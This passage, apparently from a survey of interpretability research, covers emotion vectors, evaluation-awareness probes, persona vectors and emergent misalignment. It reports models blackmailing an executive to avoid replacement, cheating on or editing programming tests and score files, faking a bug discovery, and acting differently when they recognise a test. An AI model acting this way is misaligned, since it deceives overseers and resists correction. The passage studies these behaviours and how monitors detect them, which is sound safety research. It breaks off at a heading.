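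A researcher therefore has to work out from the position in the text whose emotion a vector represents. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant called Alex, and the "desperate" vector is active while the model reads messages in which an executive begs a colleague to keep quiet about an affair. The vector becomes active again when the model writes Alex's reasoning about how little time is left. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever this vector was active would flag both passages.

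The emotion vectors mostly follow the local text. They represent whichever emotion matters most for what the model is writing or about to write. When Claude tells a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end. Consistent with this, the researchers failed to find a state that stays active throughout a conversation. These experiments give a good deal of support to the claim that Claude reacts emotionally to a particular message, but little to the claim that it has a mood lasting through an afternoon's work.

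The emotion vectors come from pre-training, and post-training changes how often they are active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

### What steering towards desperation does

In the test with Alex, the model learns that the company is about to replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely does this.

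Other vectors changed behaviour in ways that fit the particular emotion, rather than making the model behave worse in general. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. Making the "nervous" vector less active also increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant.

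The researchers saw a similar pattern when they gave the model programming tasks whose requirements it couldn't meet without cheating, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any correct method could. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failure, peaked as the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and subsided once the tests passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased this kind of cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

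The programming experiment also separates emotion's effect on decisions from its effect on writing style. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by about as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning remained composed and methodical. If the "desperate" vector only marked a style of writing, steering with it should have changed decisions only by first changing the style.

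Steering with emotion vectors also affected the model's ordinary preferences. The researchers offered the model pairs from a list of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud the elderly. The model tended to choose activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions, and steering with such a vector while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

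These results reach the grade of organisation, because the vectors change decisions over long stretches of text in ways that the name of the emotion predicts. It is unclear whether the "desperate" vector represents a feeling or a situation. Desperate characters in stories are usually trapped, and trapped characters often do something drastic, so the vector might represent having no acceptable way out. Researchers could test this with stories about people who stay calm in a hopeless situation and people who despair over something trivial. If vectors built from the two sets had the same effect on blackmail, the emotion and the situation would both matter. If only the vector from the stories about calm people had an effect, "desperate" would be a misleading label. Neither outcome would show whether the model feels anything, and Anthropic does not claim that it does.

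### Telling a test from ordinary use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when it classifies a situation as a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour with real users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case where an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was in a test.

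Much of the later work followed the method of *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Its probes are contrast vectors between testing and deployment (ordinary use). The researchers built them from six datasets at each of a model's 80 layers and kept the best probe from each dataset. They compared these probes with random directions and with simple rules based only on prompt length or special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the method to models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and found that the signal grew steadily with model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) extended the method to 11 models from three families.

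Besides prompt length, a probe can use a prompt's format as a shortcut. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the purpose of a prompt from its format. She had a language model rewrite ordinary user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For test prompts in conversational form, she used the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark. She trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from user requests, and another on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

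| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test material in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect benchmark formatting. Changing the tone made almost no difference, and the probe still classified user requests as ordinary use after they were rewritten in academic prose.

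The second probe is less convincing as a detector of context. An opening line from a dialogue gives a model no reason to think that somebody is testing it, yet the probe classified every such line as a test, so it must have picked up some other difference between the two collections of conversations. The first probe's errors may reflect a sensible inference from the format, since a model can't observe why somebody wrote a prompt, and a question with four labelled options usually does come from a test. An experiment that distinguishes awareness from format has to supply other evidence, for example by putting the same multiple-choice question after a message from a student who needs help with homework and after one from a researcher who is comparing models.

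Heidari and colleagues came closer to this by keeping format out of the training examples. They built their direction from 16 pairs of short prompts that differ in whether the model is talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". In each of six open models, the direction at its best layer separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. The chats and the benchmark still differ in style, but the result can't come from training the direction on benchmark layouts.

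They also compared the direction with what the models wrote. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated how much each output revealed awareness of being tested, from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. On individual prompts, the correlation between the internal reading and this score stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. The models may represent a test without mentioning it, in which case a monitor that reads only the text will miss it. Or the probe may measure something else, such as a type of document. With so few outputs above 0, the correlation might have been low even with a perfect probe.

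Steering four of the models towards the evaluator side raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This is only weak evidence that the direction controls how a model interprets its situation, because a direction built from the word "evaluator" could just make the model write about evaluators.

The results on Olmo3, a family of models with public training checkpoints, are consistent with the signal starting out as a distinction between kinds of text. The base models could already separate chats from benchmark questions before any assistant training. A base model sees many of both during pre-training and needs to tell them apart to predict what comes next. Supervised fine-tuning then improved the separation and rotated the direction that separates them, which hardly changed in later training. Post-training may connect this distinction to the Assistant's own situation, but a probe can't show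 that by itself.

Models trained to have a known behaviour allow a stricter check. Devbunova reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it detected an evaluation, then found a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. This shows that such a representation can control behaviour, but not that ordinary training produces one.

### "Fake" and "fictional" in alignment tests

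*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail scenario like Alex's. Before the model writes anything, the readout includes "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, "leverage" and "scandal" as the model reads about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it reads the announcement that the company will shut it down.

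Without intervention, the model never attempted blackmail in this scenario. When the researchers suppressed the representations linked to artificiality and testing, it attempted blackmail in a small minority of runs. In most runs it still refused and gave ethical reasons. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly, but not mainly, on something these representations encode. The model also almost stopped writing that the scenario was a test, but the intervention could have caused this just by suppressing such words.

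It is harder to establish what these representations mean, because "fictional" also ranks high when the model plays a character at a user's request and nobody is testing it. The words might mean that the text reads like fiction, that the events aren't real, or that somebody is watching what the model does. Only the last is awareness of a test, but any of the three could make blackmail less likely. For example, a model that treats the exchange as a story it is contributing to has no reason to use blackmail to avoid being shut down.

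To tell these apart, researchers could vary whether a prompt is a test separately from whether it sounds contrived, as Devbunova did with format. They would need realistic tests built from real company emails, and real requests that sound contrived. If "fake" follows the contrived style in both, it marks a kind of text rather than a test. They would also need the usual control of suppressing an equal number of unrelated words.

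"Fake" has other meanings in other tests. When Claude Opus 4.5 read invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, the readout contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection". The model ignored the results in its reply, so here the word marks distrust of the input. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The readout contained "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" when it wrote the word "add". Here "fake" refers to the model's own deception. In a third test, Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system being scored, and the readout contained "manipulation" as it wrote the false values. A monitor that counted occurrences of "fake" would confuse distrust of the input with deception by the model.

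The researchers also examined models that others had trained to misbehave, so they knew what to expect. One had learned to exploit flaws in programming tests. On 40 ordinary programming requests, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the readout at the start of its reply, but almost never in a comparison model's readout. One example request asked for a credit card number checker and contained nothing that suggested deception.

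Here too, there may be a simpler explanation: training on documents that describe such exploits may have been enough to make the model represent deception whenever it writes code. The words were already common after that training, before the model had practised any exploits. The signal then grew as the model learned to cheat and shrank after safety training, which suggests that it follows the behaviour to some extent.

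A second model had a hidden objective of pleasing the systems that score its replies, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even for simple arithmetic, and never in a comparison model. Training had also taught it to believe that those systems are biased, so the words could reflect that belief rather than a goal. If suppressing the two words made the model leave the chocolate out of its banana bread, but it could still describe the biases when asked, the words would be part of the objective.

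## Character traits as directions

A sycophantic chatbot might praise a hopeless business plan in one conversation and agree with a wrong date in another. If one trait produces both replies, the model's activations may contain a direction for that trait. Researchers look for this direction with a persona vector, which is a contrast vector for a single character trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises the standard way to build one, developed by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and three colleagues. The procedure needs only the trait's name and a description, so researchers can apply it to traits nobody has studied.

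### From a description to a vector

For sycophancy, the procedure has six steps:

1. The researcher describes the trait, for example as agreeing with users and flattering them whether or not they are right.
2. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation). One prompt in each pair asks for flattery and the other for candour. The language model also writes questions that give the trait a chance to show, and a rubric for scoring it.
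3. The model under study answers every question under every prompt. Five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, which are typical numbers, give 100 combinations on each side.
4. A judge, which is another language model, scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. The researchers keep coherent replies that score at least 50 under the flattering prompts or below 50 under the candid ones.
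5. They average the residual stream over all the tokens of each reply, then over the replies on each side, and subtract the candid average from the sycophantic one.
6. They repeat step 5 at every layer and choose one layer to use.

Suppose a user asks, "The law lets me stop paying rent in winter, doesn't it?" Under a flattering prompt, the model might agree and add that the user clearly knows their rights. Under a candid prompt, it might explain that the rent is still due. Across 100 such pairs, topics such as rent and winter cancel out, leaving whatever the flattering replies have in common.

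The second prompt in each pair asks for the opposite of the trait, not just its absence. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), for example, the negative prompt for empathy tells the model to respond with detachment and dismiss the person's emotional state as irrelevant. A vector built this way runs from coldness to empathy, so an ordinary polite reply falls somewhere in the middle.

Averaging over the whole reply suits a trait that affects every sentence. It works less well when a reply opens with "What a brilliant question!" and continues with 300 words of neutral explanation, because the neutral words dominate the average.

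The choice of layer varies. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a layer about halfway through each model for every trait, while *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) compares candidate layers by how much steering at each one strengthens the trait. The best layer was most often 20 in Qwen3-8B and 15 in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

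### What steering changes

Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested the vectors on Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Anthropic reports that the models talked about unethical acts when steered with the "evil" vector, flattered the user when steered with the sycophancy vector, and invented information when steered with the hallucination vector.

Zeng and colleagues applied the procedure to 53 traits, from sarcasm to the traits of a good primary school teacher. They called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. They called a trait steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, compared with 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Nearly all the rest were natural, including all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. Exaggerated or undesirable styles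 gained the most from steering. Hyperbole had the largest gain in both models, and sycophancy was among the top five in gpt-oss-20b.

The small gains for natural traits are partly a ceiling effect. A model that scores 95 for patience can't gain 10 points, even if the vector controls its patience perfectly. Subtracting the vector would be a better test, but the study didn't do this systematically. It also didn't compare its vectors with random ones. That comparison matters most for hallucination, one of the five most steerable traits in Qwen3-8B, because even a random vector may well make a model invent more facts if it is strong enough to disrupt the model.

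The procedure also requires the model to display the trait. When a system prompt contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the positive examples, so there was nothing to average.

### Reading a trait before the reply

A persona vector that controls a trait could also be used to predict it. Anthropic describes an experiment that paired various questions with system prompts ranging from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Before each reply began, the researchers projected the model's activation onto the trait's persona vector. The projection tended to be high when the reply turned out to be evil, sycophantic or hallucinated.

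This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the system prompts told the model how to behave. A vector that only detected a request for flattery would also predict flattery. A harder test is to keep the system prompt fixed and check whether the projection predicts which questions will get a sycophantic answer. Someone monitoring a commercial chatbot needs this kind of prediction, because the system prompt rarely changes and is unlikely to ask for sycophancy.

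### Preventing and predicting changes during training

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's character in ways nobody intended. In one of Anthropic's examples, training a model on wrong answers to maths problems made it more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that such changes correlated strongly with shifts in the model's activations along the matching persona vectors.

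The researchers reversed the changes by subtracting the vector from the finished model's activations whenever it ran, but this lowered the model's score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. They had more success with preventive steering, which adds the unwanted vector during training and removes it afterwards.

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the model normally has a projection of 2 on the sycophancy vector, and the training replies are easiest to produce at a projection of 8. Ordinary training will adjust the weights until the projection rises by 6. If the researchers add 6 during training, the projection is already 8, so training should change the weights little in that direction. When they remove the added vector, the projection falls back to about 2. In the experiments, preventive steering limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

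The same vectors can screen training data before anyone trains on it. For each example, the researchers calculate a projection difference:

Δ = (h̄_data − h̄_own) · u

Here h̄_data is the average activation over the reply in the training data, h̄_own is the average over the reply the model would have written itself, and u is the persona vector scaled to length 1. The projection of the training reply alone would be misleading, because some questions give a high projection whatever the answer. If the training reply has a projection of 5 and the model's own reply has 4.5, training on the example shifts the model only slightly towards the trait. If the model's own reply has a projection of 1, the same training reply shifts it much further.

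The researchers tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They trained separate models on the examples with the highest projection differences, those with the lowest, and a random selection. Compared with the model trained on random examples, the one trained on the highest showed more of the trait, and the one trained on the lowest typically showed less. The pattern held even after another language model had removed every example that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining examples were surprising, such as requests for romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions, which promoted hallucination.

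This is the study's best evidence that the vectors capture something general about a model. The researchers built them from replies to explicit instructions, then used them to predict the effect of training on ordinary conversations. The obvious alternative, having a model read those conversations, had revealed no problems.

### Trait features from a dictionary

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) used SAEs to look for cleaner directions than contrast vectors provide. It searched DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B for features related to the Big Five, the five dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality.

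For each dimension, they used 500 pairs of sentences that describe the same situation with opposite reactions. In one pair, somebody with a deadline organises the work carefully in one sentence and procrastinates in the other. They ran the sentences through the model and an SAE at every layer, and counted how many sentences on each side activated each feature. They kept features whose counts differed by more than 80, then steered with each one to see whether it changed the model's answers to open questions.

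The steering step was essential because activation rates alone did not show which features affected the model's answers. One feature was active in 88% of the conscientious sentences and 10% of the others, but steering with it barely changed the answers. Steering with an extraversion feature that had similar activation rates made the answers livelier as the strength increased.

Zhang and colleagues then chose one feature per dimension and compared each with an ordinary contrast vector on a personality questionnaire. The table shows how often the model chose answers typical of someone high in the trait.

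| Trait | No steering | SAE feature, towards / away | Contrast vector, towards / away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71% | 78% / 63% | 81% / 42% |
| Conscientiousness | 87% | 90% / 83% | 72% / 76% |
| Extraversion | 45% | 66% / 40% | 30% / 14% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 44% / 10% | 93% / 13% |
| Openness | 52% | 54% / 52% | 61% / 35% |

The SAE features always moved the score in the right direction, and at least 94% of the answers remained usable. The contrast vectors for conscientiousness and extraversion lowered the score whichever way the researchers steered. When they steered towards neuroticism with its contrast vector, the model gave usable answers to only 14% of the questions. For agreeableness and openness, however, the contrast vectors had much larger effects than the SAE features, and the SAE feature for openness had almost no effect.

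The comparison also favours the SAE features. The researchers searched every layer for these features and selected them by their effect on the output, but they tested each contrast vector at only one strength and only at the layer of the matching SAE feature, between layers 6 and 13. A contrast vector might have done much better at its own best layer and strength.

Steering with the SAE features also changed the model's scores on tests of social skills, often as personality psychology would predict. Steering towards extraversion raised the score for expressive skill from 45% to 52% and lowered the score for pursuing goals from 39% to 29%. Other results fit the predictions less well. The researchers list better anger management among the benefits of agreeableness, but steering towards agreeableness left that score at 52%, and only steering away from it changed the score.

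### Other prompts, languages and models

If a persona vector represents a trait, it shouldn't depend much on who wrote the prompts. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors for Llama-3-8B remained effective when different language models, including small open ones, wrote the opposed prompts.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B before any post-training, when it doesn't reliably follow system prompts. They instead built a vector by describing a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and having the model continue a text about what Alex would do. They built other vectors from dialogues and from stories about Alex. Without steering, the continuations had an average evil score of 1.6 out of 100. The vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories raised it by 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points on average. Each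 vector also worked on the other two kinds of text, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was too small to be statistically reliable.

The researchers repeated the procedure on versions of the model saved during pre-training. They could already extract working vectors after 0.22% of pre-training, and these vectors also steered the finished chat model. But their directions differed greatly from those of the final vectors. This is usually measured by the cosine, which for two vectors of length 1 is u₁ · u₂. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training. This is far higher than for two random directions in thousands of dimensions, but low enough to show that a vector can steer a trait without being the single direction for that trait.

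The direction for a character trait can also vary with language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, used the persona-vector method in 31 languages to separate Qwen3-32B's assistant character from other roles. The average cosine with the English vector was 0.92 for languages that are common on the web, 0.86 for less common ones and 0.71 for rare ones. A cosine of 0.71 means an angle of about 45 degrees, so a push along the English vector moves activations about as far sideways as along the local vector. The vectors for rare languages were also half as long as those for common ones, so the activations for assistant replies and replies in other roles lay closer together. A language model translated all the prompts and no native speakers checked them, which may explain some of the difference. Yoo and colleagues also cite Kim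 and Kang, who found that "evil" vectors transfer better from common languages to rare ones than the other way round.

*Intrinsic Guardrails* reports that the arrangement of trait directions stays stable when researchers fine-tune a model on harmful data, and that vectors from the original model still work in the fine-tuned one. This helps with monitoring because a company would otherwise need to build new vectors after every round of training.

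Most of these experiments use models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers built emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a similar way, which suggests that the approach also works on larger commercial models, although emotions don't last the way character traits do.

Long conversations are a more serious gap. Anthropic proposes using persona vectors to detect drift, but a monitor would need to distinguish drift from a change of subject. The emotion vectors mostly followed the local text, and persona vectors could do the same. If a user asks for a wedding speech at turn 40, the sycophancy projection will probably rise because wedding speeches are full of praise. A researcher could check this by asking the same factual question at turn 2 and turn 40 and comparing the projections and the answers.

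### An instruction or a trait

The flattering replies come from a model told to flatter, so the vector might represent "I have been told to act this way" rather than sycophancy itself. Steering can't distinguish the two, because adding either representation would make the model flatter the user.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues partly answer this by taking their vectors from a model that was not trained to follow instructions, so the vectors can't represent obedience to a system prompt. But the text still describes Alex as evil, and the vector could represent that description. The training experiments are more convincing because fine-tuning on wrong maths answers involves no request to be evil or sycophantic, yet the model moves along both vectors as its behaviour changes.

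Even if the sycophancy vector has nothing to do with instructions, it may not be specific to the assistant's own character. An honest assistant produces sycophantic text when it writes lines for a fawning courtier in a play. If the vector is active there, it has the same limitation as the emotion vectors, which represent fear regardless of who feels it. Researchers could check whether the vector's activity differs between the courtier's lines and the assistant's own comments on the play, in a conversation where the assistant criticises it frankly.

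### Scores from another model

A language model judge selects the replies used to compute the vector, and usually a language model also scores whether steering worked. If the judge mislabels polite replies as sycophantic, the vector will partly represent politeness. Steering with it will make the model more polite, and the same judge will score its replies as more sycophantic.

Such judges can disagree with human experts. Zhang and colleagues had a large Qwen model and three psychologists assess whether steering with each of 723 candidate features changed a trait in the expected way. The model accepted 286 features. The psychologists accepted 138, including 103 that the model had also accepted, so they rejected nearly two thirds of the model's selections. Judging a subtle change between several answers may be harder than scoring one openly flattering reply. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report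 high agreement between their judge and human raters, and they also repeated their analysis with a second judge.

Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to judge all their results, including those from gpt-oss-20b itself. On three traits in a neutral third model, its scores produced curves similar to those from GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in the original study. This comparison didn't cover the other 50 traits, and two language models can make the same mistake.

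*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's Big Five scores from where its activations on a neutral prompt fall between those on prompts that ask for a trait and prompts that ask for its opposite. This method relies less on scoring text, but it assumes that the direction between the two kinds of prompt represents the trait. Measuring behaviour that can be scored without a judge would be a better check. For sycophancy, researchers can count how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects.

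### Overlapping traits and bundled behaviours

Traits that people consider separate may have vectors that point in similar directions. Suppose the vectors for sycophancy and optimism have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Pushing the activation 5 units along the sycophancy vector also moves it 3 units along the optimism vector. The overlap can also cause a sycophancy monitor to flag a cheerful but honest reply.

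Several results suggest that trait directions often overlap. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses 275 vectors in activation space for roles such as doctor or pirate. It took four perpendicular directions to account for 70% of the variation among them in Google's Gemma, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to traits, using 240 vectors. In OLMo-3, the vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel during pre-training, which suggests that they are connected.

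Training on wrong maths answers increased evil, sycophancy and hallucination together, so a shift along the sycophancy vector could predict sycophancy only because all three traits rose. To show that the vector is specific to sycophancy, researchers need to check that it predicts sycophancy better than the evil and hallucination vectors do.

Researchers can use the ablation formula to subtract the part that two trait vectors share. But if flattery involves some optimism, subtracting what their vectors share removes part of the flattery trait.

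Zeng and colleagues tested how traits combine by steering Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both became much weaker in 40. In all 40 of those failures, both traits were steerable. The researchers conclude that natural traits act as an anchor. A simpler explanation is that the model already shows natural traits without steering, so interference between the vectors weakens them less. The researchers also added both vectors at full strength. Two perpendicular vectors of length 5 add up to a vector of length about 7, which may have been too large for the model. Repeating the test at lower strengths would show whether the traits conflict or the combined vector was too large.

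A single vector can also combine several behaviours. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the sycophantic replies they used to compute their vectors into three kinds: accepting a false premise, avoiding direct criticism, and validating the user's emotions. The third was rare throughout, and the second became less common during pre-training. The vector averages these behaviours, so its content depends on which ones the prompts elicit. An SAE feature may be narrower, like the one for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet.

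A company that wants to make its chatbot less sycophantic might steer the model against a sycophancy vector. If that vector comes mostly from replies full of compliments, steering may remove the compliments while the model continues to accept false premises. Users might then trust the chatbot more, even though it would agree with their mistakes as often as before. Scoring flattery and acceptance of false premises separately after steering would reveal the problem.

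## Persona features and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, training a model on wrong answers to maths problems made it more evil. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

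Most of the model's answers were still harmless. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

### Why a change of persona would explain it

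Suppose a model is trained on thousands of replies that recommend driving with worn brakes or ignoring the oil light. It could learn to give bad advice only about cars, or it could change its representation of who is writing. Somebody who confidently gives dangerous advice about brakes is probably careless or malicious about other things too. If the model already represents that kind of writer, activating the representation makes all the training replies more likely at once. Activating it also changes the model's answers on other subjects. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money to a user who needed money quickly.

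The security course fits this explanation because insecure code written to teach a class is not evidence of a malicious author.

If the explanation is right, the representation should exist before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning should make it more active. Activating it in a model that has not been fine-tuned should produce the same bad behaviour.

### The toxic persona feature

The car maintenance example comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any field made it misaligned, meaning it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger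 effect than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned too, so the effect can't just come from undoing that training.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers compared its SAE features before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version.
2. They ran the original model and nine misaligned ones on 44 prompts, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
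3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
4. For each of these, they found the highest steering strength that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect.

The most effective feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, had ranked tenth by increase in activation. When they steered the original GPT-4o towards it, the model answered like a comically evil character. Asked to design a religion, for example, it proposed one based on power over others. Steering misaligned models away from the feature suppressed their misalignment.

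Another experiment tested why fine-tuning would activate this feature. The researchers steered the original model with the feature, without changing any weights, and measured the loss on each set of training examples. The loss fell on all the sets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the sets of correct advice. Activating the feature therefore helps the model predict bad advice about cars or health, so fine-tuning on that advice can lower the loss by strengthening the feature.

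The researchers also trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, rewarding wrong answers instead of giving the models examples to copy. These models became misaligned too, and some referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. A reward carries much less information than a full answer, so this result suggests that the training drew on something the models already represented.

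### Detection and reversal

In the study, the change in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, partly because the researchers had selected the feature using many of the same models. The results from models trained on mixtures of good and bad data are more useful. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

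A monitor's alarm at 5% could be an early warning or a false alarm. An alarm would have been justified in one case, where GPT-4o was fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero for misalignment on the main evaluation, but the feature was more active in it than in a comparison model. In other tests, it was also more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight.

Reversing the misalignment took very little good data. The researchers fine-tuned a model trained on insecure code on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. This reduced misalignment to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed above its original level. Good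 advice from another field seems to suppress the broad misbehaviour without fully undoing what the model learned.

### Rival explanations

Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that a single direction controls misalignment across fine-tunes. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team computed a contrast vector between a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Nadaf confirmed that different fine-tunes converge in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by comparing versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The shifts in their activations had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights.

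The persona account predicts a shared direction, but that direction could also represent harmfulness in general, with no connection to a character. Each fine-tune could even create the direction anew. To rule that out, researchers have to find the direction in the model before it is fine-tuned.

In 2026, Soligo and colleagues proposed that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. According to the forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, they found that a generally misaligned solution consistently reaches a lower loss on the narrow training task. If so, training should rarely find a narrow solution unless something forces it to. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally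 well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

That search is compatible with the persona account, under which the general solution is easy because the model already has a suitable character and activating it lowers the loss. Finding a harmful direction that lowered the loss just as much but was unrelated to any character would help distinguish the two accounts. Wang and colleagues could test this by repeating their loss measurement with features for danger or factual error.

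Nadaf considers a third possibility, which he calls accumulation. Training changes whichever directions help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behaviour, without any inference about an author. To test this, he looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same reply after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Only the description of the speaker changed, so the difference in activations had to come from it.

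He did this in four fields and found four directions in each. The sets overlapped by 0.513 on a scale where random directions would score 0.00078. He then removed these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised the rate from zero to 45.4%, while adding a random vector had no such effect.

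These results suggest that the misalignment relies on a representation that existed before the harmful training. But when Nadaf removed the directions, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, so the removal may have eliminated its ability to represent any bad character. Removing the directions only after training eliminated just 36% of the misalignment, so other mechanisms may also contribute.

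His evidence on intent is weaker. The first training step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose, but ordinary chat data favoured them more than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for insecure code. This model's answers therefore didn't reproduce the security-course result, which is some of the best evidence that models make inferences about the author.

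### When steering backfires

One result seems to contradict the persona account. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona direction. Misaligned answers rose from 24.0% to 51.2%, whereas steering with a random vector of the same length reduced them to 15.5%. In a separate experiment on code, steering towards the persona during training did not cause broad misalignment.

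Both results fit the way preventive steering works. Training tends to strengthen a persona less when researchers already supply it, and if they subtract it, the weights have to change further to compensate. Nadaf's method differs because it removes the whole component each time the model runs, including anything the weights have added to offset the removal.

### Replications in other models

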